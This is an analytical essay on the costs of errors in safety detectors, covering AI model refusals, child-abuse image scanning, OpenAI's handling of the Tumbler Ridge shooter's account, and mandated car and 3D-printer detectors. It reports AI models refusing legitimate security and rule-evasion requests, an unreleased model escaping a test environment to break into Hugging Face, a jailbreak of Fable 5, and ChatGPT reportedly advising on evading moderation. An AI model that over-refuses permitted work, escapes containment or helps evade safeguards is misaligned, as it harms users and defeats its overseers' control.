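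Anthropic said the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. Secrecy could help with that, because people who don't know a filter exists have no reason to look for a way around it. But the company had described the hidden limit in a public document, so a determined competitor could have read about it as easily as Goldman did. Anthropic apologised a day after the launch and made the restriction visible. The restriction remains and now covers what the company calls a narrow set of tasks.

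### A refusal during a break-in

Delay does little harm to most users, but it can do serious harm to someone responding to an attack. The title of *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) refers to the time that security teams lose when a model refuses legitimate work. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the company's security research arm.

Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but the model refused, so the company switched to the open model GLM-5.2, which did the analysis. Bianco says the switch delayed the response but not by how long, so his account can't show how much damage the refusal caused. Cisco Talos sells emergency help with break-ins, among other security services, so it benefits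 if companies worry about being unprepared.

The example still shows who can work around a refusal. Hugging Face runs open models as its business and had the skills to switch to one quickly. A hospital or town council with a small security team would probably have had to do the work by hand. The same false positive can therefore harm a poorly equipped defender much more than a well-equipped one.

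Bianco also argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. That is a little too strong, since some attackers buy resold access to protected models and presumably have a reason to pay for it. But refusals hinder people least when they have a substitute ready. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep a second model available. For a hospital, testing a backup model before an emergency is probably more realistic than running all its own AI.

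### Helping people break bad rules

Most studies of excessive refusal use requests that only sound harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about common methods of shoplifting. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines requests that do involve breaking a rule, but one that doesn't deserve obedience. Its examples include a tenant who wants to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families and a journalist who wants to evade censorship by an authoritarian government.

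The researchers described four cases in which a rule may not deserve obedience: the authority behind it is illegitimate, the rule itself is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a good reason for an exception. They combined these with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments and armies to landlords and social clubs. A control group contained fair, properly applied rules that a model should not help people evade.

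Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 requests in the voice of ordinary users. Each request had to ask for help breaking the rule, not for help drafting a complaint or finding a lawyer. Automated checks rejected cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the user wanted to do something independently wrong, such as forging a document. Two people reviewed 200 of the finished cases, and each accepted 98%.

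The team sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 sorted the answers without being told which model had written them. An answer counted as help only if the user could use it to get around the rule. Everything else counted as a refusal, including sympathetic answers that suggested a legal route instead.

| Requests | Share that got usable help |
|---|---|
| Fair rules (control) | 4.2% |
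| Rules that don't deserve obedience | 24.6% |
| The same, without dangerous content | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4 family, rules that don't deserve obedience | 7.7–10.8% |
| Grok 4, rules that don't deserve obedience | 58.0% |
| Grok 4, fair rules | 33.5% |

The models refused 14,650 of 19,430 requests about bad rules (75.4%), partly because 57.4% of the requests called for knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as knowledge of computer security. But the models also refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't. Grok 4 helped most often, mainly because it was more permissive in general. It also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules. Gemini and Claude were the best at telling the two kinds of rule apart, though no model did it well.

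In 57.5% of the cases about bad rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, but they often refused anyway. Pattison and colleagues conclude that something overrides the models' moral reasoning. The size of this effect is uncertain because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 credited models with such reasoning too often, though the reviewers agreed closely with GPT-5.4 about which answers were refusals.

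The 75.4% figure probably overstates how often models wrongly fail to help users. The test counts referring someone to a tenants' rights group as a refusal, yet a person who could face eviction may be better off with that referral than with a trick for hiding a child from the landlord. Every user in the test also told the truth about the rule. In real use, a model has only the user's account, and people who want to break a fair rule often believe it is unfair. But that uncertainty justifies questions and warnings more than a flat refusal, particularly when the worst result is that someone breaks a housing association's rules.

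The researchers also worry that public advice about bad rules will gradually become harder to find. People used to share it in forums, where others could read it later. If they ask a chatbot instead and it refuses, they get no answer, and the next person finds no discussion to read.

### When a false alarm becomes an accusation

Software that scans for images of child sexual abuse can do far more harm to an innocent person than a chatbot's refusal does, because a flag can lead to a police report. The scanning works in two different ways.

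Image matching looks for pictures that investigators have already identified. The widely used program PhotoDNA shrinks a picture, converts it to shades of grey, divides it into a grid and measures how brightness changes within each part. This gives a list of numbers that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The software compares these numbers with those of known images and reports a match if they are close enough. A parent's new photograph should almost never match, since it isn't one of the known images.

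A classifier instead estimates whether a previously unseen picture shows abuse. It can find new victims, which matching can't, but it has to assess nudity, age and context from the image alone. An innocent family photograph can contain much of what the classifier is designed to detect.

In August 2022 The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco, whom it called Mark. In February 2021 his small son had a painful swelling in the groin, and a nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment, because the pandemic had made visits difficult. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Mark's phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them, and Google disabled his account two days after he took them.

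Mark lost his email, contacts and photographs, as well as his phone number, since Google was his phone company. He explained the medical reason in an appeal, and Google refused to restore the account. The police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. Their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark by phone or email, because Google had closed both. Even after Mark sent Google the police report, the company kept the account closed.

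A human reviewer at Google had looked at the images before the company reported them. Google later said that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. The reviewer did not have the nurse's request and so repeated the classifier's mistake. The law also encourages Google to be cautious, because US companies must report apparent abuse material that they find and can be fined if they don't.

Nobody knows how many people have had an experience like Mark's, but German police count how many of the reports they receive involve nothing criminal. US companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards those about users in Germany to the Federal Criminal Police Office. The office received 205,728 such reports in 2024 and found that 99,375 of them, or 48.3%, involved nothing criminal under German law.

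Critics of scanning often cite this share as the software's error rate, which it isn't. A false-positive rate compares wrong flags with all the innocent pictures that the software scanned, and the police never see the pictures it let through. Suppose that companies scanned 10 billion innocent images from German users in a year, a number chosen only for illustration. Even if every non-criminal report had come from one wrongly flagged image, the false-positive rate would be

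$$\frac{99{,}375}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.001\%$$

or about one image in 100,000. The 48.3% is closer to the complement of precision, the share of flags that were wrong, which can be large when the detector rarely errs.

The share of reports in Germany that turn out to involve legal material is not an exact measure of how often detection software is wrong. Some reports come from users or moderators, and software may correctly identify a picture that German law permits, such as some intimate pictures that teenagers make by consent and keep for their own use. Irish police figures for 2020, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained, separate some of these cases. Of 4,192 reports, the police confirmed abuse material in about 20% but classed only about 11% as false positives.

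Although the German number is a poor measure of the software, it is still useful for measuring how much private material reaches the police when no crime has been committed. Each of those reports takes up an officer's time and may expose someone's family photographs or private messages to strangers.

### The case for starting too strict

Anthropic defends Fable 5's broad filters mainly on grounds of timing. It estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Launching with a broad filter gave programmers and analysts the new model immediately. Biologists could still use the older model, so they were no worse off than before.

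A filter that is too strict is also easier to correct than one that is too loose. A company can loosen a filter later, as Anthropic did with biology in August, but it can't take back instructions that a model has already given to a would-be poisoner. If people can download the model, the company can't withdraw the capability at all. Suiche had complained about losing access to the better model, but according to InternetUA, he still thought companies should start with very strict limits and relax them gradually, because accidentally letting a dangerous request through would be worse.

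This is a good argument for a temporary filter, but each more capable model can restart the waiting period. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong safeguards on security and biology, and directs organisations in those fields to apply for verification. An independent researcher who can't get verified may never get past the over-blocking that comes with a launch.

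The argument also assumes that over-blocking is easy to undo. That is true when a question goes to a weaker model instead, but an hour lost during a break-in may be impossible to recover, and Mark never got his account back. When a false positive does lasting damage, the same reasoning supports caution about acting on a flag.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and review

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the software has flagged them. Fable 5 labels answers that come from the older model, so users know to check them or look elsewhere. This also helps misusers by showing them that their attempt failed, but a refusal would usually show them that anyway.

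The notice is much more useful if it gives a reason. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can get a refusal because of text they have never seen. Anthropic warns of the same problem with Opus 5. Rewording the question won't help if the cause is a line in an attached file. A company could name the category and the file without revealing which words triggered the classifier. This would help honest users considerably while helping attackers only a little.

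Users also need a way to get the decision changed. Anthropic invites them to report wrongly blocked requests and says the reports help it improve the filters. That may spare other people the same error later, but it doesn't settle the user's own case. An appeal would settle it if the company answered in time. Someone with a closed account can perhaps wait two days for an answer, but a team responding to an attack can't wait an hour. For urgent work, the company has to check the user beforehand or offer a substitute immediately.

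Companies can afford human review if they save it for the decisions that matter most. In the earlier example, a detector that was 99% accurate wrongly flagged 9,999 of a million requests. If a fifth of those users appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 330 hours. That time would be worth spending to avoid closing about 2,000 innocent people's accounts, but not to review questions that a weaker model had already answered.

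Mark's case shows that the reviewer also needs the right evidence. A second person who sees only the same picture will often make the same mistake. Google could have asked him for the clinic's message before closing the account for good, and it could have reconsidered after the police finding. When a child may be in danger, a company can't always wait for an explanation before it reports an image. It can still keep the person's email and photographs intact while the police investigate, and restore access afterwards.

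The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some of this. Companies that store users' content must give reasons when they remove it or close an account. Larger online platforms must also offer a free appeal and can't leave the decision to software alone. But the right to appeal covers services that publish users' content, so it probably doesn't extend to private photo storage, where Mark's problem arose, or to a chatbot's refusal.

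Companies would have more reason to avoid wrongly blocking users if they bore more of the resulting harm. A wrongly blocked user may cancel a subscription, but most of the harm falls on the user, and the company may never hear about it. Refunding blocked requests that turn out to be harmless would be a small start. Publishing how many appeals succeed, and how long appeals take, would let customers compare how companies treat users they wrongly flag.

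## Who pays when misuse gets through

When a detector misses a misuse, most of the harm falls on people who may never have used the product. A pedestrian hit by a drunk driver didn't choose the car's software, and a hospital attacked by a hacker had no say in how strict the hacker's AI model was. They can't switch to a safer product or ask for a stricter detector, and they may never learn that a detector could have stopped the harm. A user who is wrongly blocked, by contrast, usually notices and can complain to the company.

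### When a flag is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a particular use is misuse, given everything the software knows about it. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of blocking a legitimate use and $C_{FN}$ the cost of letting a misuse through, counting the harm to everyone. Blocking does damage only if the use is legitimate, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Allowing the use has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. The software should therefore flag and block the use when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, or

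$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is a 1/1,001 chance of harm, or about 0.1%. The software should block a request that has a one-in-500 chance of being harmful, even though 499 of every 500 such blocks would stop legitimate users. A detector can therefore be worth using even when nearly all its flags are wrong. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the software should allow the same request.

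The rule needs the actual probability of misuse. A classifier's score of 0.9 can correspond to a much lower probability if its developers trained it on data in which harmful requests were common.

$C_{FN}$ should also count only the harm that blocking would prevent. If nine in ten blocked people would do the same damage with a substitute, the block prevents a tenth of the harm, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

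The threshold also depends on the response. Suppose that reporting an innocent person to the police is 200 times as bad as refusing their question, and that either response would prevent the harm. The threshold for a report is then 200/1,200, or about 17%. A company should therefore refuse a user who has a 5% chance of planning serious harm, but not report them to the police.

### The costs that reach the company

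A company that sets its own threshold has a financial reason to count only the costs that reach it. Let $a$ be the share of the cost of a wrongful block that the company bears, and $b$ its share of the cost of a miss. Its own costs are lowest if it blocks when

$$p > \frac{a\,C_{FP}}{a\,C_{FP}+b\,C_{FN}}$$

If the shares $a$ and $b$ are equal, the threshold doesn't change, so a company that bears a tenth of each cost makes the same choice as one that bears everything. Unequal shares change the threshold. Suppose a wrongful block costs 1 in total, of which the company loses 0.1 in cancelled subscriptions, and a miss costs 1,000, of which the company loses 1 in bad publicity. The company's threshold is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, roughly 90 times what it would be if the company bore all the costs. Allowing a request with a 5% chance of serious harm would therefore minimize the company's own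 expected loss.

A company that fears a scandal or a government ban may instead block too much, and many users thought Anthropic did so when it launched Fable 5. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company blocks too much or too little, because only the company sees what its detectors flag and what its staff decide. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects that the only people examining these safety systems also make money from them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes him in a report on the case that has tested this arrangement most severely.

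### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen others, and killed herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy but told nobody outside the company, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has also said it tries to avoid over-enforcement because a police visit can distress the account holder.

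The victims' lawyers describe that decision differently. According to their complaints, OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. No court has yet tested either account. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered the chats made public, so outsiders will at least be able to judge how alarming they were.

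After the ban, the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed her. The company discovered the account only after the shooting, when her name became public.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

OpenAI made two different kinds of error. It failed to detect the second account. It did detect the first, and people read what the detector had found, so a more accurate classifier would have changed nothing in that case. Reporting the first account to the police would have required a different rule, or reviewers who applied the existing rule differently.

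The individual conversations also contained warnings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises court filings in which OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI offers these numbers in its defence, but they also suggest that the model repeatedly detected a problem and nobody acted on the pattern. ChatGPT didn't refuse everything, either. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Mother Jones magazine described ChatGPT giving the attacker advice on avoiding moderation and on 3D-printed guns. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

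OpenAI also says that, after a series of safe completions, she complained about the new version of ChatGPT and said she would use another AI tool. Her use then fell by more than 90%. The plaintiffs date the relevant update to autumn 2025, months after the ban, so she was probably using the second account. If so, the model was answering her cautiously while OpenAI didn't know it had already banned her. The safeguard may have driven her away from ChatGPT, but it didn't stop the attack.

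OpenAI was right to treat a ban and a police report as separate decisions, because a mistaken report does far more damage. It is harder to say whether OpenAI had set the standard for a report too high. British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but nobody knows what the police would have found in June 2025, or whether it would have mattered eight months later.

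One terrible outcome also can't show how many similar accounts belonged to harmless people. In a hypothetical example, 50 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning mass shootings and discuss them with it. The company's software and reviewers together report 90% of those 50 and 0.01% of everyone else. The police receive 45 correct reports and about 50,000 about harmless people, which is roughly 1,100 false reports for each correct one. If police visits prevent one in ten of the reported attacks, there are about 11,000 false reports for each attack prevented. Some people would accept that to save eight lives. But many of the people visited would be writing fiction or in mental distress, and a visit by armed police can itself cause harm.

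### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now sends more cases to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI said that the new criteria would have led it to report the account it banned in June 2025. But it said this after learning the outcome, and it gave no figure for how many other accounts it would report under them.

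The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would re-examine old cases under the new criteria. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

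Canadian law has changed less. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced in June, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. It would not require AI companies to report anyone. By the cost rule, this is a good response to weak evidence, since an unnecessary helpline number does an innocent user very little harm. But ChatGPT had already recommended help to the Tumbler Ridge attacker hundreds of times, so the requirement might have made little difference to her.

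The bill would also make companies publish how many times they notify the police and their criteria, "if any", for doing so. A review after five years would consider whether to make reporting compulsory. The Next Web's *Canada wants to ban under-16s from social media* cites officials who expect the bill to take about a year to pass and the new system to be running 18 months after that.

### The US order against Claude Fable 5

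In June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's judgement about acceptable risk. Three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, the Trump administration ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the administration cited national security. Anthropic said the order covered foreigners inside the US, including its own employees. The company responded by disabling both models for everyone.

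Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks this was the real aim and that export controls were a convenient legal tool for blocking Americans as well. But the order, as Anthropic described it, applied only to foreign nationals.

A jailbreak had prompted the order. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to point out security flaws in code after it first refused. About 100 security experts then signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They argued that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" and damaged America's lead in AI without any real risk to justify it. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and the heads of several security companies, which have a commercial interest in access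 to good tools.

The model returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, once Anthropic had added its stricter security classifier.

Both sides were worried about third parties. The administration feared what hostile users might do with the models, while the experts feared for everyone whose software would go unrepaired. In computer security, $C_{FP}$ can be much larger than one user's annoyance, because a flaw that a defender doesn't find may expose millions of people. Stokel-Walker gives the example of Mozilla, which used the earlier Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed in one version of Firefox. This shows what defenders can gain from such a model, but not what they lost in those three weeks. Similarly, the jailbreak shows that someone could get past the safeguards, but it was researchers who did so.

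Under the cost rule, a complete shutdown is hard to justify because it treats every use as if a detector had flagged it, which makes $p$ the base rate of misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in a million uses were harmful. A shutdown would then be worthwhile only if each misuse did about 10,000 times as much harm as the loss of a legitimate use. If the shutdown prevented only a tenth of that misuse, the ratio would have to be about 100,000. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, which suggests that withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little of the harm the jailbreak had revealed.

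The experts therefore had the better argument about this jailbreak. The government's case is stronger if the jailbreak suggested that more dangerous ones existed, since a pause gives the company time to look for them. But the order treated allies and adversaries alike, and Swire argued that weaker defences in allied countries' banks and power grids would hurt American security too. He compared the order to the US restrictions on exporting encryption in the early 1990s, which the Clinton administration later relaxed.

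Governments can also give more weight to the harm from allowing a model than to the harm from restricting it. Voters may blame an official who allowed a model that criminals then used in an attack, but they are unlikely to trace a later break-in to a flaw that nobody found because the model was unavailable.

### Making companies pay for misses

Lawsuits can make the company that chose the threshold pay for a miss. British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026. Their case is the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in the same California federal court, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province wants OpenAI to cover public spending on policing, health care, demolishing the school and building a new one. Taxpayers would otherwise pay for this, although they had no say in how OpenAI handled dangerous accounts.

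The central claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened someone. OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's special duty to warn. It has a point, because a therapist knows each patient and has professional training, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The difference is smaller once trained investigators have read a particular user's conversations. No court has yet applied the duty to an AI company.

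OpenAI has a simpler defence in another lawsuit, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. That is harder to argue about an account that OpenAI's own staff reviewed and banned.

If courts hold companies responsible only for what they knew, companies have a reason to know less. A company that never reviewed violent conversations would have no record of deciding not to call the police. British Columbia also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly, so a company that had promised nothing might escape that claim as well. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the law would have to require companies to make a reasonable effort to look for serious threats, which means more monitoring of private conversations.

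Liability can also push the threshold too low. The table uses the earlier example, in which losses total 1 for a wrongful block and 1,000 for a miss.

| What the company pays | Cost to it of a wrongful block | Cost to it of a miss | Its best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm from both errors | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Only lost business and bad publicity | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| All the harm from misses, but only lost business from wrongful blocks | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
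| A tenth of the harm from each error | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% |

If a company must pay for every miss while wrongly blocked users bear most of their own losses, its cheapest policy is to over-block, with a threshold ten times too low. Courts could avoid this by awarding smaller damages for misses or by making companies compensate the people they wrongly block. They could also hold a company liable only if its safeguards were unreasonable, but a jury that has just heard about a school shooting may find it hard to judge the threshold by what was known beforehand.

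### The incentive to report too much

The B.C. government (2026) wants Canada-wide rules on when AI companies must report credible risks. A clear rule would leave less of the decision to a company that may be worried about its reputation, and companies would handle similar threats the same way whichever chatbot the person used.

If the law penalises companies for missed reports but not for needless ones, a cautious company will report almost everything. The law on reporting child abuse images already has this imbalance, and many of those reports involve nothing criminal. Threats in conversation are harder to assess than images, because a novelist or an angry teenager may write the same words as someone planning an attack.

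Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes compulsory reporting for this reason. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he warns that a low standard for reporting would expose users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch them more closely. He also expects the same standard to spread to email, text messages and stored documents. He would first require companies to publish their reporting criteria and the number of reports they make, then add common standards later if the criteria seem too strict. In *Everything All At Once* (2026), he welcomes Bill C-34's reporting provisions because they largely follow this approach.

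If OpenAI had published its requirement for imminent planning, outsiders could have questioned it before anyone died, though publication alone wouldn't have made the company call the police in 2025. Geist thinks a company should answer for whether it followed its own process. That is too generous if the company can choose a weak process, so someone else has to be able to reject its choice.

Some critics expect Bill C-34 to increase reporting to the police, even though it creates no duty to report. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will lead companies to monitor conversations and disclose more of them. This is plausible, though the bill would penalise a company for hiding its reporting practices, not for making few reports.

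Lawmakers who want compulsory reporting could limit the damage by requiring it only after a trained person has reviewed the conversation, and by protecting companies that followed an approved standard in good faith. Police could also tell companies which reports turned out to involve a real threat. Without that feedback, a company knows how many people it has reported but not how many were dangerous, so it can't estimate the $p$ on which the decision depends.

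## How mandated safety features should be tested

If a detector works badly, it is much harder to change or remove when the law requires it in every new car or 3D printer than when a company installed it by choice. Customers also can't avoid its errors by choosing another brand. Lawmakers have good reason to ask for evidence that a feature works before they require it. In two recent cases, US legislators passed the requirement first and left others to find out whether anyone could build the technology.

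### The car mandate

The law that MADD supports, Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, to require technology against impaired driving in new passenger cars. The system must passively monitor how someone drives and accurately identify impairment, passively and accurately detect a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, or combine the two. When it detects either condition, it must prevent or limit the car's operation. The breathalysers that courts order for convicted drunk drivers don't qualify as passive because the driver has to blow into them.

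The deadline for the rule was 15 November 2024, with an extension of up to three years allowed if no rule could meet the general requirements of vehicle safety law. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, commits the agency to issuing the rule but gives no date. NHTSA had found no product on sale that detected alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion article that opposes the mandate, reports that the agency hadn't formally proposed a rule by 24 October 2026.

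NHTSA is still planning basic research. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates Process Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* describes a planned prototype that would combine several kinds of data about the driver and the surroundings. The agency has also sought approval to study a dashboard warning light for drunk drivers. Opponents in Congress have tried to end the mandate. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news service, reported in February that the law had survived an attempt to strip its funding. In May, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) proposed repealing Section 24220.

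### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually, by stopping sober drivers or by letting impaired ones drive. It doesn't show how it reached that range, and the simplest calculation gives a larger number:

$$227{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 227{,}000{,}000$$

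The agency's range would fit if only a tenth of cars had the system, as might happen a few years after a rule took effect, but the report doesn't mention such an assumption.

An alcohol-detection system that was right 99.9% of the time about both impaired and sober drivers would make nearly all its errors on sober ones. NHTSA cites a federal estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. At that rate, the system would miss about 127,000 impaired trips and wrongly stop almost 227 million sober ones. Only about 36% of the drivers it stopped would be impaired. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year could expect one wrongful stop in that time.

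Overall accuracy is also a misleading target. A system that never stopped anyone would be right about every sober driver, which would make it about 99.94% accurate, more accurate than the system in NHTSA's warning.

NHTSA knows of no developer that claims to be close to 99.9% accuracy on both false positives and false negatives. The agency describes the error rate around the legal limit as unacceptably high. Suppose a sensor's readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.005. With the cut-off at the legal limit of 0.08, the system would stop a driver at 0.07 about 2.3% of the time and miss a driver at exactly 0.08 half the time. Lowering the cut-off to 0.07 would catch about 98% of drivers at the limit, but it would also stop half of those at 0.07.

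### A test that manufacturers can predict

Vehicle safety law requires an objective test procedure. A manufacturer certifying a car must be able to know with certainty whether it would pass an NHTSA test. Human volunteers make this difficult because they absorb alcohol at different rates and breathe differently each time.

NHTSA is therefore developing proxy devices, which give a sensor the same input on every test. It has a prototype that simulates the breath of an alcohol-impaired person, and it is exploring an equivalent for touch sensors, which analyse the skin with light. Cameras that look for signs of impairment in a driver's eyes and face would need other tools. NHTSA can't yet study how a real car affects breath and touch sensors, because no production car has them. NHTSA's earlier report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), adds that the test methods need to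 cover false positives.

The car's response needs to be tested separately from the detector. Keeping a parked car from moving is fairly safe, but NHTSA warns that stopping a car in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. Even a perfectly accurate detector could cause crashes if the car responded unsafely.

### Two printer laws with a way out

New York and California also passed requirements for technology that nobody had shown to work in ordinary use, but both laws allow the requirement to lapse or be delayed if it proves infeasible. New York's Executive Law 837-aa (New York State Senate) requires state agencies to convene a group of experts in subjects including 3D printing, artificial intelligence, gun regulation and product safety. The group has a year to recommend minimum performance standards and protections against circumvention. Unless it reports that blocking isn't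 feasible, the state then has nine months to write the rules. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE* (Public.Law) contains the sales ban that would follow a year later.

As enacted, California's AB 2047 requires the state's Department of Justice to check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International has issued a standard yet and, if so, to decide whether it shows that blocking is feasible.

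| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges feasibility | A group of experts convened by the state | The Department of Justice, using an ASTM standard |
| Time limit for that judgement | One year after the group first meets | No duty to keep checking if ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029 |
| Time to write the rules | Nine months | Up to 24 months |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the rules or guidance |
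| Error rates fixed by the law | None | None |
| Main exemption | Licensed gunsmiths, with state approval | Printers used only for entertainment props |

New York's steps add up to about three years, so its ban could begin in mid-2029. California's could begin much later. In June 2026, staff of the California Senate's public safety committee had information that ASTM would publish in mid-2028. If the department then took all the time it is allowed, the ban would start in 2031.

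New York's procedure is better designed because its experts have to say directly whether the feature is feasible. Publishing a standard for what a product should do doesn't prove that any product can do it. California's department would also need test results, but the law doesn't require anyone to produce them. New York's group doesn't have to test a printer either, and can satisfy the law with recommendations alone.

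### What California removed from its bill

The June draft of AB 2047 was more specific about testing. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it required standards for both kinds of error and made developers confirm that evasion with known gun files was acceptably rare. The Attorney General could inspect printers if a manufacturer's paperwork suggested that the blocking might not work, and could seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

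The enacted law contains none of these provisions, nor the draft's crime of disabling the software in order to make guns. The Department of Justice must still describe minimum performance standards, but it can choose whether to include error rates. It could approve any printer that checks each file against an up-to-date list, even if the software stopped one harmless print job in twenty.

It was reasonable to drop the criminal offense, since unlicensed gun printing is already illegal in California, but the error rates should not have been dropped. Legislators may have thought it too early to choose the numbers, and the public safety committee's staff couldn't find any performance standards for such software. But a law can require an agency to set and publish limits for both errors without specifying the limits itself, as the June draft did.

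The definition of blocking technology makes a limit on false positives more important. Under it, a printer may start only if the software has determined that the file would *not* produce a gun. Read literally, this means the printer must refuse a file the software can't interpret. Manufacturers worried about breaking the law would have a reason to block doubtful files and little legal reason to print them.

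### What the test should contain

A regulator should first set separate limits for false positives and false negatives, then calculate how many of each to expect in a year of normal use. For cars, the trip and impairment estimates make this calculation possible. Nobody knows what share of print jobs are gun parts, so a printer test should give results for several plausible shares.

Someone other than the manufacturer should choose the test cases. Some should be public, so that developers know what kinds of file or driver to expect, and the rest should stay secret, so that developers can't tune the detector to pass. Testers also need to replace the secret cases regularly, because developers learn something about them from each result. New York's library of gun files, which may include scans of seized guns, would be a valuable source. Because manufacturers will use the library to develop their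 detectors, the state could hold back its newest scans for a year to use as secret cases. California makes independent testing easier by protecting people from civil liability if they share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology.

A secret test conflicts with the rule that car makers must know in advance whether they will pass. Publishing the procedure and the passing score while hiding the individual cases would reduce the conflict, but a car maker near the limit still couldn't be certain of passing. If the test is fully public, however, software can be designed to detect it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. An impairment detector could similarly learn to recognise NHTSA's artificial breath. NHTSA could keep its predictable test for certification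 and separately monitor cars on the road, where manufacturers don't control the conditions.

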